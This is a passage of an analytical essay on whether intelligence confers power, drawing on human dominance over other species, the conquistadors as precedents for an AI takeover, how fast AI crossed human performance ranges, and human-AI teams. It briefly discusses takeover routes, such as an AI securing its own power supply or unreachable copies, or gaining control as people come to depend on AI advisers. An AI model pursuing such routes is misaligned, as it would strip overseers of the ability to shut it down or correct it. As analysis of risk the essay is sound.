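Some rows compare humans with whole groups of species, which makes humans look less impressive than they are. Antarctic krill, a single species, weighs about as much as humanity, and few other animal species come close. Several estimates are also rough. The bacteria could weigh ten times more or less, and *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) argues that the count of 20 quadrillion ants is almost certainly too low, because surveys miss many that live in soil and treetops.

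Weight is a poor guide to power. Cattle outweigh people, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), but only because people breed them and decide when they die. Changes in weight do show how quickly human control has spread. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, by the Weizmann Institute's figures. Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain, and people who quote them have largely ignored this, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*.

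Body weight also leaves out the energy that people use outside their bodies. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* that wild land animals, including insects, weigh about ten times as much as humanity, but people move about forty times as much body weight over a year as those animals do. Most of that human movement is in cars and on motorcycles. All wild land mammals together use about 2 gigawatts to get around, which one large power station could supply, whereas human transport uses about 4,000 gigawatts.

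People use 64% of all land, but much of it only lightly. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) counts most open woodland as grazing land unless it was already classified as something else. Plant growth is a better measure of how heavily people use an area. People take 68% of potential growth on cropland but only 15% on grazing land, counting both what they harvest and what no longer grows because they changed the land. The global figure is 19% or, by the method in Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), 30%. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues, 2025) combines plant growth with a measure of ecological disruption and finds that 60% of the world's land has passed a local limit for healthy ecosystems.

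People also hunt, fish and collect thousands of vertebrate species, far more than any other predator. *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* attributes the change in people's relations with prey to better hunting and fishing technology, commerce and trade. In *Fear of the human ‘super predator’ in native marsupials and introduced deer*, McGann, Johnson and colleagues (2024) played recordings to Australian animals and found that the marsupials feared human voices more than the sounds of dogs, wolves or Tasmanian devils. Earlier experiments on four other continents had found the same.

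### The measure that matters for AI

A machine could have great power without reproducing or weighing much, so rankings by number and weight are of little use for understanding AI. A very large effect on the planet is not quite the right measure either, because an organism can have one without intending or controlling it. More than two billion years ago, bacteria filled the air with oxygen, which changed the Earth more than people have, but they were not trying to change the atmosphere and could not have stopped.

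The returns argument is about the power to change the world as one intends, and the gorilla problem is about control over another species' future. Humans have far more of both than chimpanzees do, so premise 2 is true.

Human control over other species has limits, though, and the hardest species to control aren't the most intelligent. People have deliberately eradicated two viruses, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, but have tried for centuries to get rid of rats and mosquitoes without success. They could wipe out the great apes far more easily, because large animals that breed slowly are easier to control than small ones that breed fast. People are also large and slow to breed, although there are far more of us than there are great apes and we live almost everywhere.

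### Removing one cause at a time

Premise 3 is that humans gained their power through better thinking. Humans also have hands that can grip and throw, unusual endurance, fire, a broad diet, domesticated species and large populations. One way to weigh these causes is to imagine humans without each one, then look for other animals that have it.

| Cause removed | What people would probably lose | Animals that have something similar |
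|---|---|---|
| Grasping hands | Most tools, fire and writing | Chimpanzees and other primates |
| Accurate throwing | Safe hunting, until they invented traps or bows | None to the same degree |
| Endurance | Long chases and some long journeys | Wolves, horses |
| Fire | Cooking, metals and engines | None |
| Broad diet | Many of the places they live | Rats, pigs, bears |
| Domesticated species | Farming and cities | Ants that grow fungus |
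| Large populations | Most specialised work | Ants, krill |
| Human cognition | Fire, farming and complex tools | None |

Endurance, a broad diet and large numbers are not enough, since other animals have them without controlling other species. Cognition may not be enough either. Dolphins are among the most intelligent animals, but they can't hold a spear, and no animal could light a fire underwater. If human ancestors had lived in the sea, their brains might have given them little power. An AI with no access to robots, computers it could break into or people willing to act for it would be in a similar position.

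Cognition still differs from the other causes in two ways. Fire, farming and large populations all depended on it, whereas people without endurance could still have had all three. Cognition can also compensate for other weaknesses. Someone who can't outrun an antelope can trap it in a pit covered with branches, but running further can't make up for being unable to think of the pit.

The result also depends on when the cause disappears. If people lost their hands tomorrow, they would still have their knowledge and could operate some machines by voice. If their ancestors had lost their hands two million years ago, there would probably have been no stone tools and perhaps no large brains. Cooking with fire may also have helped feed a growing brain. Cognition was therefore partly a result of other causes in the table.

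Some human effects on nature may need hardly any intelligence. *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers* describes simulations of about a hundred food webs, each with an average of 41 species, to which the researchers added an omnivore that did no thinking but could switch between many kinds of prey. On average, about four species died out even if the omnivore fed heavily on no species, and about eight died out if it fed heavily on half its possible prey. Real people, however, had to invent boats, hooks and nets to eat so widely.

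Cognition seems to best explain why humans became dominant and chimpanzees didn't, since chimpanzees already had hands and a fairly broad diet. This supports premise 3 as a claim about these two species, but it doesn't show that the same cognitive change would have brought power to an animal with flippers instead of hands.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a 2023 forum post, argues that intelligence doesn't regularly bring control, because there are no examples among animals other than humans. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and sometimes lions, and are presumably more intelligent than either. But they don't reshape their surroundings to keep these animals out, and leopards and lions quite often kill them. The author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the rest. The post concludes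 that humans differ from other animals in kind, and leaves open whether AI will differ from humans in a similar way.

Chimpanzees sometimes gather to threaten a leopard, and have killed leopard cubs, so the case is slightly less simple than the post suggests. But the argument requires only that chimpanzees don't decide whether leopards survive as a species, and they don't. Like Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice, this is good evidence against a general rule that the more intelligent species dominates, though it can't show how much intelligence would be enough.

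A reply to the post suggests why stronger or cleverer animals often leave others alone. It cites the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Suppose two animals want food worth 4 points, and losing a fight subtracts 10 points.

- If both fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, an average of −3.
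- If only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.
- If neither fights, they share the food and get 2 each.

When a fraction *p* of the population fights, a fighter's expected payoff is 4 − 7*p* and a peaceful animal's is 2 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so evolution can produce a stable population in which 40% fight. Being better at fighting brings a limited advantage as long as the loser can still do serious damage or the better fighter sometimes loses.

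Weapons that work at a distance make fighting less dangerous for whoever holds them. If a spear reduces the harm from losing a fight from 10 to 1, its owner can expect 1.5 from fighting an opponent that fights back, instead of 0 from giving way, and 4 from attacking one that doesn't, instead of 2 from sharing. Fighting is then always the better choice. This fits another commenter's suggestion that intelligence became much more useful once humans could make weapons, perhaps just a bow, that were better than other animals' natural ones.

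On this account, a species can become more intelligent for a long time with little effect on its rivals, and then gain a lot of power quite quickly. An AI that people could easily switch off would also have a lot to lose from a conflict. It would have much less to lose if it controlled its own power supply or had copies that people couldn't reach, even if it were no more intelligent.

Intelligence can be a disadvantage in some contests. Suppose two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will beat a sensible opponent, because the opponent can avoid a crash only by swerving. People could in principle restrain a more intelligent AI with a threat that would be carried out automatically, provided the AI believed the threat and couldn't disable it.

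### Chapman's objection about timing

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, raises a different problem in his book *Better without AI*, which a reply to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes: "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He thinks technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He adds that greater innate intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the Industrial Revolution, and that nobody knows much about intelligence's role in scientific progress.

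He is surely right about the Industrial Revolution. *Circling the drain* puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million. It is now about 8 billion, a two-thousandfold increase, though our brains are much the same. One commenter on the forum post remarks that nobody would credit an AI with human-level intelligence if it took 100,000 years to work out how plants grow. People who compare a machine with "a human" often have an educated modern adult in mind.

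But humans have had power over other species for more than a few thousand years. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, the world lost around half of its land mammal species weighing more than 40 kg, and Bar-On and colleagues say that people contributed to the losses. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 lost species and connects the losses with the arrival of humans. Australia lost most of its giant animals many thousands of years before the Americas did, and people had also reached Australia much earlier. The climate was changing too, so researchers disagree about how much of the loss people caused. Climate is a poor explanation for the extinctions in New Zealand, though, where giant birds, the moa, survived the end of the ice age and died out soon after people landed about 700 years ago.

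The effect of these early hunters can't have been due to their numbers. 11,000 years ago, when many of the largest mammals had already gone, there were 4 million people. At 50 kg each, they weighed 200,000 tonnes, less than a thousandth of the 300 million tonnes that *Circling the drain* gives for all vertebrates at the time. They also couldn't have relied on farm animals or crops, since most of them had none.

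Extinctions are better evidence of a species' effect than of its power, because they can be unintended. Rats have wiped out many island birds without planning to, and human hunters presumably didn't intend to run out of mammoths. But killing a mammoth was deliberate, and no group of chimpanzees could have done it. Humans had also spread to every continent except Antarctica by about 15,000 years ago, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. People survived Arctic winters with bodies adapted to the tropics by making clothes and shelters. This is better evidence of power than the size of their range, since leopards live from southern Africa to the far east of Russia.

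Chapman's claim is more plausible for the time before 50,000 years ago, which is about five sixths of the history of *Homo sapiens*. Unlike chimpanzees, people already cooked then and, according to another reply to the forum post, depended on food preparation methods learned from others. But there is little sign that they decided the fate of many other species. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* describes the human way of life as growing from that of an omnivorous primate to one that affects the whole planet, largely through accumulated cultural techniques.

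This long delay is a good argument against the idea that a better brain brings power immediately, but a weaker one against premise 3, because chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and developed nothing comparable. After the last ice age, people on several continents began farming independently within a few thousand years of each other. They had probably been capable of it for a long time, and a warmer, steadier climate gave them the opportunity, while chimpanzees went on foraging through the same change in climate.

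The delay is also a poor guide to how long machines would take. Early humans had to invent writing, metalworking and science, whereas language models start with much of human culture.

### Conquests between people with the same kind of brain

Human conquests show that groups with similar brains can differ greatly in power. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, discussed three such conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and overthrew the Aztec empire by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532 and soon captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, against states with far more people and wealth.

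Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over the world without being more powerful than everyone else combined. He thinks the conquerors succeeded because they had somewhat better technology and much better strategy and diplomacy. He attributes their better strategy and diplomacy to experience rather than talent. The Portuguese, for instance, had been capturing ports and building forts along the African coast for about a century.

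The number of Spaniards is misleading, however, because they were only about 1% of the army that made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. By Kokotajlo's own account, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. One could almost as well say that the city of Tlaxcala and its allies defeated the Aztecs with Spanish help. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of them too.

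Disease also did much of the damage. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and before he returned to besiege the city. The Incas had just fought a civil war, which may have begun because an epidemic killed the previous emperor. Kokotajlo answers that even if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, the conquerors would still have beaten an enemy vastly larger than themselves. But an epidemic can also kill the commanders and the people who grow the food, and the remaining tenth may then be unable to fight as an army.

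Albuquerque is a better example because disease gave him no such advantage in Asia, but he captured ports rather than empires, and Portuguese ships were good at carrying heavy guns. Technology may also explain more of the American conquests than Kokotajlo suggested. He described the gap as modest, but one of his readers cited a military historian who thought indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia.

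Kokotajlo also denies that he picked a few lucky successes out of many failures, but some Spanish expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom only four are known to have reached Mexico alive. After reading several history books, Kokotajlo said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed. The corrections don't undo his main point that a small group can bring down a much larger power if it finds allies and arrives at a bad moment for its opponents. But Cortés had more than a "small advantage" once his allies and smallpox are included.

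These cases help both sides of the argument about AI. Critics of premise 3 can point out that the Spaniards had no better brains than the Aztecs, so a huge difference in power doesn't require a difference in brains. Neither does a difference in toolkits like the one between Tasmania and Victoria.

People worried about AI can reply that this makes a takeover easier, because a machine would not need to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, and it might not need new weapons either. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but it comes to depend on them so heavily that the AIs end up in charge. The Tlaxcalans made a similar bargain when they sided with a powerful ally against an enemy they already hated.

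A difference in brains probably matters most for whether the weaker side can catch up. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. The Japanese then studied Western industry and weapons, and in 1905 they won a war against Russia. Chimpanzees have lived near people with bows for thousands of years but have never made a bow, which fits Hanson's point that they could not copy the human advantage. Catching up also takes time. Japan had about fifty years, but the Aztec empire fell less than three years after Cortés landed.

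## How long machines have taken to cross the range of human ability

Japan had about fifty years to catch up with Western industry. The time people would have to prepare for more capable AI depends partly on how quickly AI goes from weak to outstanding human performance. Bostrom expected this to take "a few moments", but in games it took decades. Language models have improved much faster than game-playing programs did, at least in mathematics, but not nearly as fast as Bostrom suggested.

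### Chess

The first complete chess program dates from about 1957 and played like a human beginner. Forty years later, in 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at 49 years, ending in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, which no human has matched. It doesn't use the 1997 match as the endpoint because a player can win one match without being stronger overall. The 1957 starting date is less certain, since it comes from a graph that gives no sources.

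The ratings use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the difference is *D*, the weaker player can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player who is 200 points behind can expect 24% of the points, and one who is 400 behind can expect 9%. For a gap of 700, 10<sup>1.75</sup> is about 56, so the weaker player can expect 1/57, or 1.7%. That is roughly three or four draws in 100 games, with no wins.

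Vinding argues that the human range in chess is wide compared with the room above it. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would reach about 3600. Carlsen is therefore more than 2,500 points above the beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine, the reverse of what the village-idiot-to-Einstein scale would suggest. Vinding adds that machines needed four decades and a million times more computing power to get from novice level to Kasparov's, though he accepts that chess is only one limited game.

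Chess programs seem to have passed 3600 already. In November 2026 the strongest, Stockfish, had a rating of about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a group of volunteers who play programs against one another. But Elo ratings have meaning only within one pool of players, and adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would not change any predicted result. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the same version of Stockfish 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, for two variants of chess that shuffle the starting positions. Programs on these lists play each other and not people, so nobody can compare 3650 directly with Carlsen's 2882 or use the lists to determine whether Vinding's ceiling is right.

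A low ceiling might also be due more to chess than to minds. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A program that never lost would then score half the points against a perfect opponent, and so have the same rating, even if it understood the game much less well. Draughts has already reached this point. Researchers solved the game in 2007, so a computer can now play it without losing to any opponent. Science and business have no such limit.

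Progress in chess did not slow as programs approached the level of the best humans. By AI Impacts' figures, the top program gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when its rating reached 3558. The early ratings are rough, but the figures show no sign of a sudden jump at the human level or a stall just above it.

### Go and other tasks

Both sides can cite Go. Slate Star Codex notes that programs went from never having beaten a professional to being overwhelming world champion in six months. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that they were better than beginners by 1987, so the crossing took more than thirty years. Programs spent many of those years at about the level of someone who had studied for a few months, until researchers found a better way to search through possible moves.

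The table gives dates for five tasks. For draughts, AI Impacts (2020) puts the crossing at over 30 years.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | 1950s | 1994 | over 30 years |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

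Some of these dates are uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with programmers for its starting date. Its end date is that of DeepMind's AlphaStar's 5–0 win over a strong professional, but he was only about 13th in that year's standings. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand can.

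Naming what is in photographs is the one task on which machines crossed the human range quickly. In the ImageNet contest, a program sees a picture and gets five guesses at what it shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its human baseline from five people, who were right 81% of the time on average. The first program to beat them, in 2012, got about 85%. The best trained human, the better of two people who had practised for the purpose, got about 95%, and a program passed that in 2015. Nobody has devoted their life to naming photographs, as thousands have to chess, so programs may have crossed the human range quickly because it was narrow.

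Even the last part of the range can take machines very different amounts of time to cross. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson went from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best in two or three years. Programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina started just below expert level but took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

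The list is also a biased sample. It can't include tasks where machines have not finished crossing the human range, and AI Impacts mentions that robots were still fumbling and slow at handling objects. It also leaves out arithmetic, where almost any working electronic calculator was far faster than a person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that developers tested some programs only against experts, so nobody can date the start of the crossing for those tasks.

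These times measure how long researchers took, not how long a machine takes to learn. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started chess with only the rules, played against itself on Google's specialised chips, and within four hours had crossed the entire human range and reached the level of a leading version of Stockfish. It could do this only because people had spent sixty years working out how to build such a program and the computers to run it.

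### Language models up to late 2026

Language models are a better test of Bostrom's prediction than chess programs, because the prediction was about general intelligence and chess programs only play chess. In 2023 one forum user reasoned that if GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly at the level of a chimpanzee, and GPT-4, from 2023, was above the village idiot, then Yudkowsky's diagram implied an AI Einstein within about a year, but none appeared. Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had visualised.

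AI has since improved quickly at mathematics. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school pupils. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their systems a year later. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026).

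On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was written so that a computer could check it line by line, and the community that maintains the checking software certified it the next day.

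Alexander once illustrated a very fast takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Actual progress was slower. The first language models to reason at length, which appeared in late 2024, were already far better than a cow at mathematics, and the proof came about two years later, with a mathematician guiding the approach.

Progress on practical work is easier to track on a continuous scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model completes nearly every ten-minute task, half of the one-hour tasks and almost none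 that take a day, its horizon is one hour, even if its successful attempts take only minutes.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In AXRP episode 47 (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours and 50 minutes. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The latest figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the three are not strictly comparable.

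METR also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had found the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven years at the threefold rate and a little over three at the tenfold rate. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

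However, a longer horizon does not necessarily mean a higher place in the human range. A weak programmer may never finish a task that takes an expert an hour, and a patient beginner can finish some jobs that take weeks.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the chart with a "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" had turned out "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", which he blamed partly on youthful idealism. But he pointed out that the gap was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject.

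Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. That is short compared with the history of AI, and far shorter than the time machines took to cross the human range in chess, but much longer than "a few moments". Yudkowsky's own phrase from 2008, "weeks or hours", referred to an AI that improves itself, so his concession doesn't settle whether that prediction is right.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, brought the exchange to the forum LessWrong. He had long considered the diagram the most obvious example of Yudkowsky being wrong about how AI would develop. Several people objected that the diagram was about how much room there is above Einstein, and Shlegeris agreed that he had been careless. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly, and that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein,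 not about the room above Einstein.

One participant thought it was too soon to call the diagram a mistake. In December 2024 the best available models barely reasoned, and eight months later two systems had won gold at the Olympiad. If AI reached Einstein's level within a couple of years, the diagram would have held up. That forecast now looks good for mathematics.

### Whether human text slows models down

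Other participants tried to explain why language models had stayed near the human level for years. The most interesting suggestion is that the models learn mainly by imitating human writing. Text by ordinary people is plentiful, so a model can quickly learn to perform roughly as they do. Text that would teach it to think like an outstanding scientist is scarce, and somebody has to collect or create it. If this is right, the slow progress comes from one way of building AI and is little evidence of how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are. A different kind of AI might still go from one to the other very quickly.

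A sceptic replied that nothing measurable had slowed. METR's time horizons had kept growing, and somewhat faster, as developers relied less on imitating more text. Someone else thought both were right, but about different spans of time. A single training run takes a model from random output to roughly human performance in months, just as AlphaZero learned chess in hours. The years are spent on the research needed to get from one generation of models to the next.

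The results of 2026 suggest that learning by imitating people limits models less in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can reward correct ones. A computer can't check advice on running a company this way, so models may stay near the level of their human examples for longer at that task.

Another participant suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. A person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does, which suggests that people still learn more from each example. A critic answered that this is weak evidence about what machines could do. A program can easily play more games against itself, so nobody has tried hard to make it learn from fewer, and its network is also far smaller than a brain. If models do rely on knowledge in this way, though, their progress is direct evidence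 of what knowledge can achieve but only indirect evidence of what better thinking could.

### Why there is no single crossing date

Any estimate of how long language models took to cross the human range depends on the start and end points chosen. Suppose a job has four parts, and AI passes the average worker at the first in 2021, the second in 2024, the third in 2026 and the fourth in 2032. AI reached human level in 2021 if one part is enough, but not until 2032 if all four are required. Language models could recall more facts than any person while they were still worse than most people at keeping track of a long project. Participants in Shlegeris's discussion thought AI might already be better than the least capable therapists and tutors, but doubted that it could replace even poor workers in jobs that require weeks of independent work.

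Unevenness can also make progress seem to slow near the human level, as another forum user suggested in 2023. A program far below people does well only where its strengths matter, so every improvement in those strengths raises its results. Near the human level it fails mostly because of its weaknesses, so its results improve only as quickly as the weaknesses do. Chess programs were better than grandmasters at spotting short tactical sequences years before they beat Kasparov, but their poor long-term strategy held them back. This may partly answer Alexander's puzzle of why such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out to a human level.

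Even with agreed dates, it would be hard to say whether a crossing was fast for the distance covered. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Test scores can rank models, but a small gain in score could be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The width of the human range is hard to measure for the same reason. In chess it covers more than 2,000 Elo points, but for abilities with natural units, such as running speed, the range across nearly the whole population is often only a factor of two or three, according to a commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*.

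### Room above the best humans

The record shows more clearly that machines didn't stop at the human level in most of these tasks. In October 2017 a new version of AlphaGo won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May. By Elo's formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months, all of it above the level of the best human. School examinations such as the Olympiad can't measure this kind of progress, because no contestant can do better than a perfect score. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence, since mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years, although Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how far above them Claude is on its own.

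A machine needs only a fairly small lead over people to beat them. A player with Rybka's rating of 2902 could expect to take about 53% of the points from Carlsen at his best. A player rated 3558 could expect 98%, if the two scales were comparable, and another 700 points would add less than two percentage points. The lead needed for a 98% score is only about half the distance between an average player, at around 1500, and Carlsen, so in this one respect chess supports the idea that a modest advantage in ability can be decisive.

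But both players start a game of chess with the same pieces. In 2014 Stockfish started two games a pawn down against Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-best player, and won one and drew the other. It would almost certainly have lost if it had started without its queen, and an AI in conflict with people would begin with far fewer resources than they have.

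## Whether people working with AI keep pace with AI alone

People in conflict with an AI would have AI systems of their own, which is one reason to think they are unlike chimpanzees. How much those systems would help depends partly on whether a person working with an AI does at least as well as the AI alone. If so, people should keep up with any AI that is no better than their own. If the person makes the results worse, people will have a reason to leave more and more decisions to AI.

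### Chess teams against engines

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, says that in 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player can consult a program during the game. In the first match he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

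Freestyle tournaments let teams use as many people and programs as they liked. Chess players call these mixed teams "centaurs". Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the June 2005 event with three computers, beating teams that included strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1398. Without computers, a player rated 1685 could expect about 1% of the points against a grandmaster rated 2500. Kasparov credited the pair's skill at directing their computers' analysis, which evidently mattered more than skill at chess.

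Beating other teams doesn't show that centaurs were better than computers alone. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, compared the two in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He took 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by unaided programs from the same years, and used a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate every move. Equally good groups would each have taken about half the top places. The teams took 85 of the top 100 for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly less than half for the average size of their mistakes. The second comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because some of the programs with the smallest mistakes had more time than they did. Overall, people probably still helped in those years, but not by much.

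No single chess tournament marks when people stopped helping programs play better. Kevin Kelly reported that centaurs, teams of people and programs, won 53 games at a 2014 event and unaided programs won 42, though these totals depend on how many of each took part. Nearly nine in ten games were draws in the correspondence chess world championship that finished in 2022, where players had days for each move and could consult programs. By then the choice of human partner rarely affected the result.

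The human in a centaur team can find it hard to know when to overrule the program. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) point out in *Modeling the Centaur* that people on a team can ask each other what they are good at, but that this is "not an option" with a neural network that can't explain itself. The difficulty grows as the program improves. Suppose a program chooses badly in 5 positions out of 100, and its partner corrects three of those choices but spoils two good ones. The team makes four mistakes instead of five. If a better program chooses badly only once in 100 positions, and an equally skilled partner still catches 60% of bad choices and spoils two good ones, the team makes 2.4 mistakes on average, while the program alone would make one.

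People can also learn from a machine and then play without it. In a 2025 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated ideas found in AlphaZero's play but not in human games. They then chose AlphaZero's moves in similar positions more often than before. This is good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, but the grandmasters remained far weaker than the program.

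### The 2024 meta-analysis

Chess might be unusual, since programs became so much stronger than people. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at a much wider range of tasks. They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 results.

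To combine results from such different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary), with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

| What the combination was compared with | Kind of result | Average effect (*g*) |
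|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two | Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two | Creating content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two | People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two | The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people considerably, but on average whichever of the two was stronger would have done better alone. The gain for creating content comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creating content and choosing between options is statistically significant.

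The last two rows matter most for the future, because AI keeps improving and people, on most tasks, don't. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with one research group's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. At recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision, so bad judgement about when to trust the AI directly affected the result.

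Showing people the AI's explanations or its level of confidence made no significant difference, even though these are the usual suggestions for helping people judge a machine's advice. Dividing the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each do only what they are better at, might be more effective, but only three of the experiments tried it and their results were inconclusive.

The results also vary enormously between experiments, which the averages don't show. Nearly all of these experiments were done before the wide use of large language models, which can discuss a problem instead of just giving an answer.

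### Medicine, forecasting and programming

Discussing a problem with an AI has not reliably brought people up to the AI's level. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials of doctors using GPT-4. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the second, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the same level as GPT-4 alone. The doctors using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform it in either trial.

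People without medical training fall much further behind AI alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Those using the models often left out details the model needed, and sometimes missed the right answer among its suggestions. A model that asks better questions could fix the missing details more easily than the missed answers.

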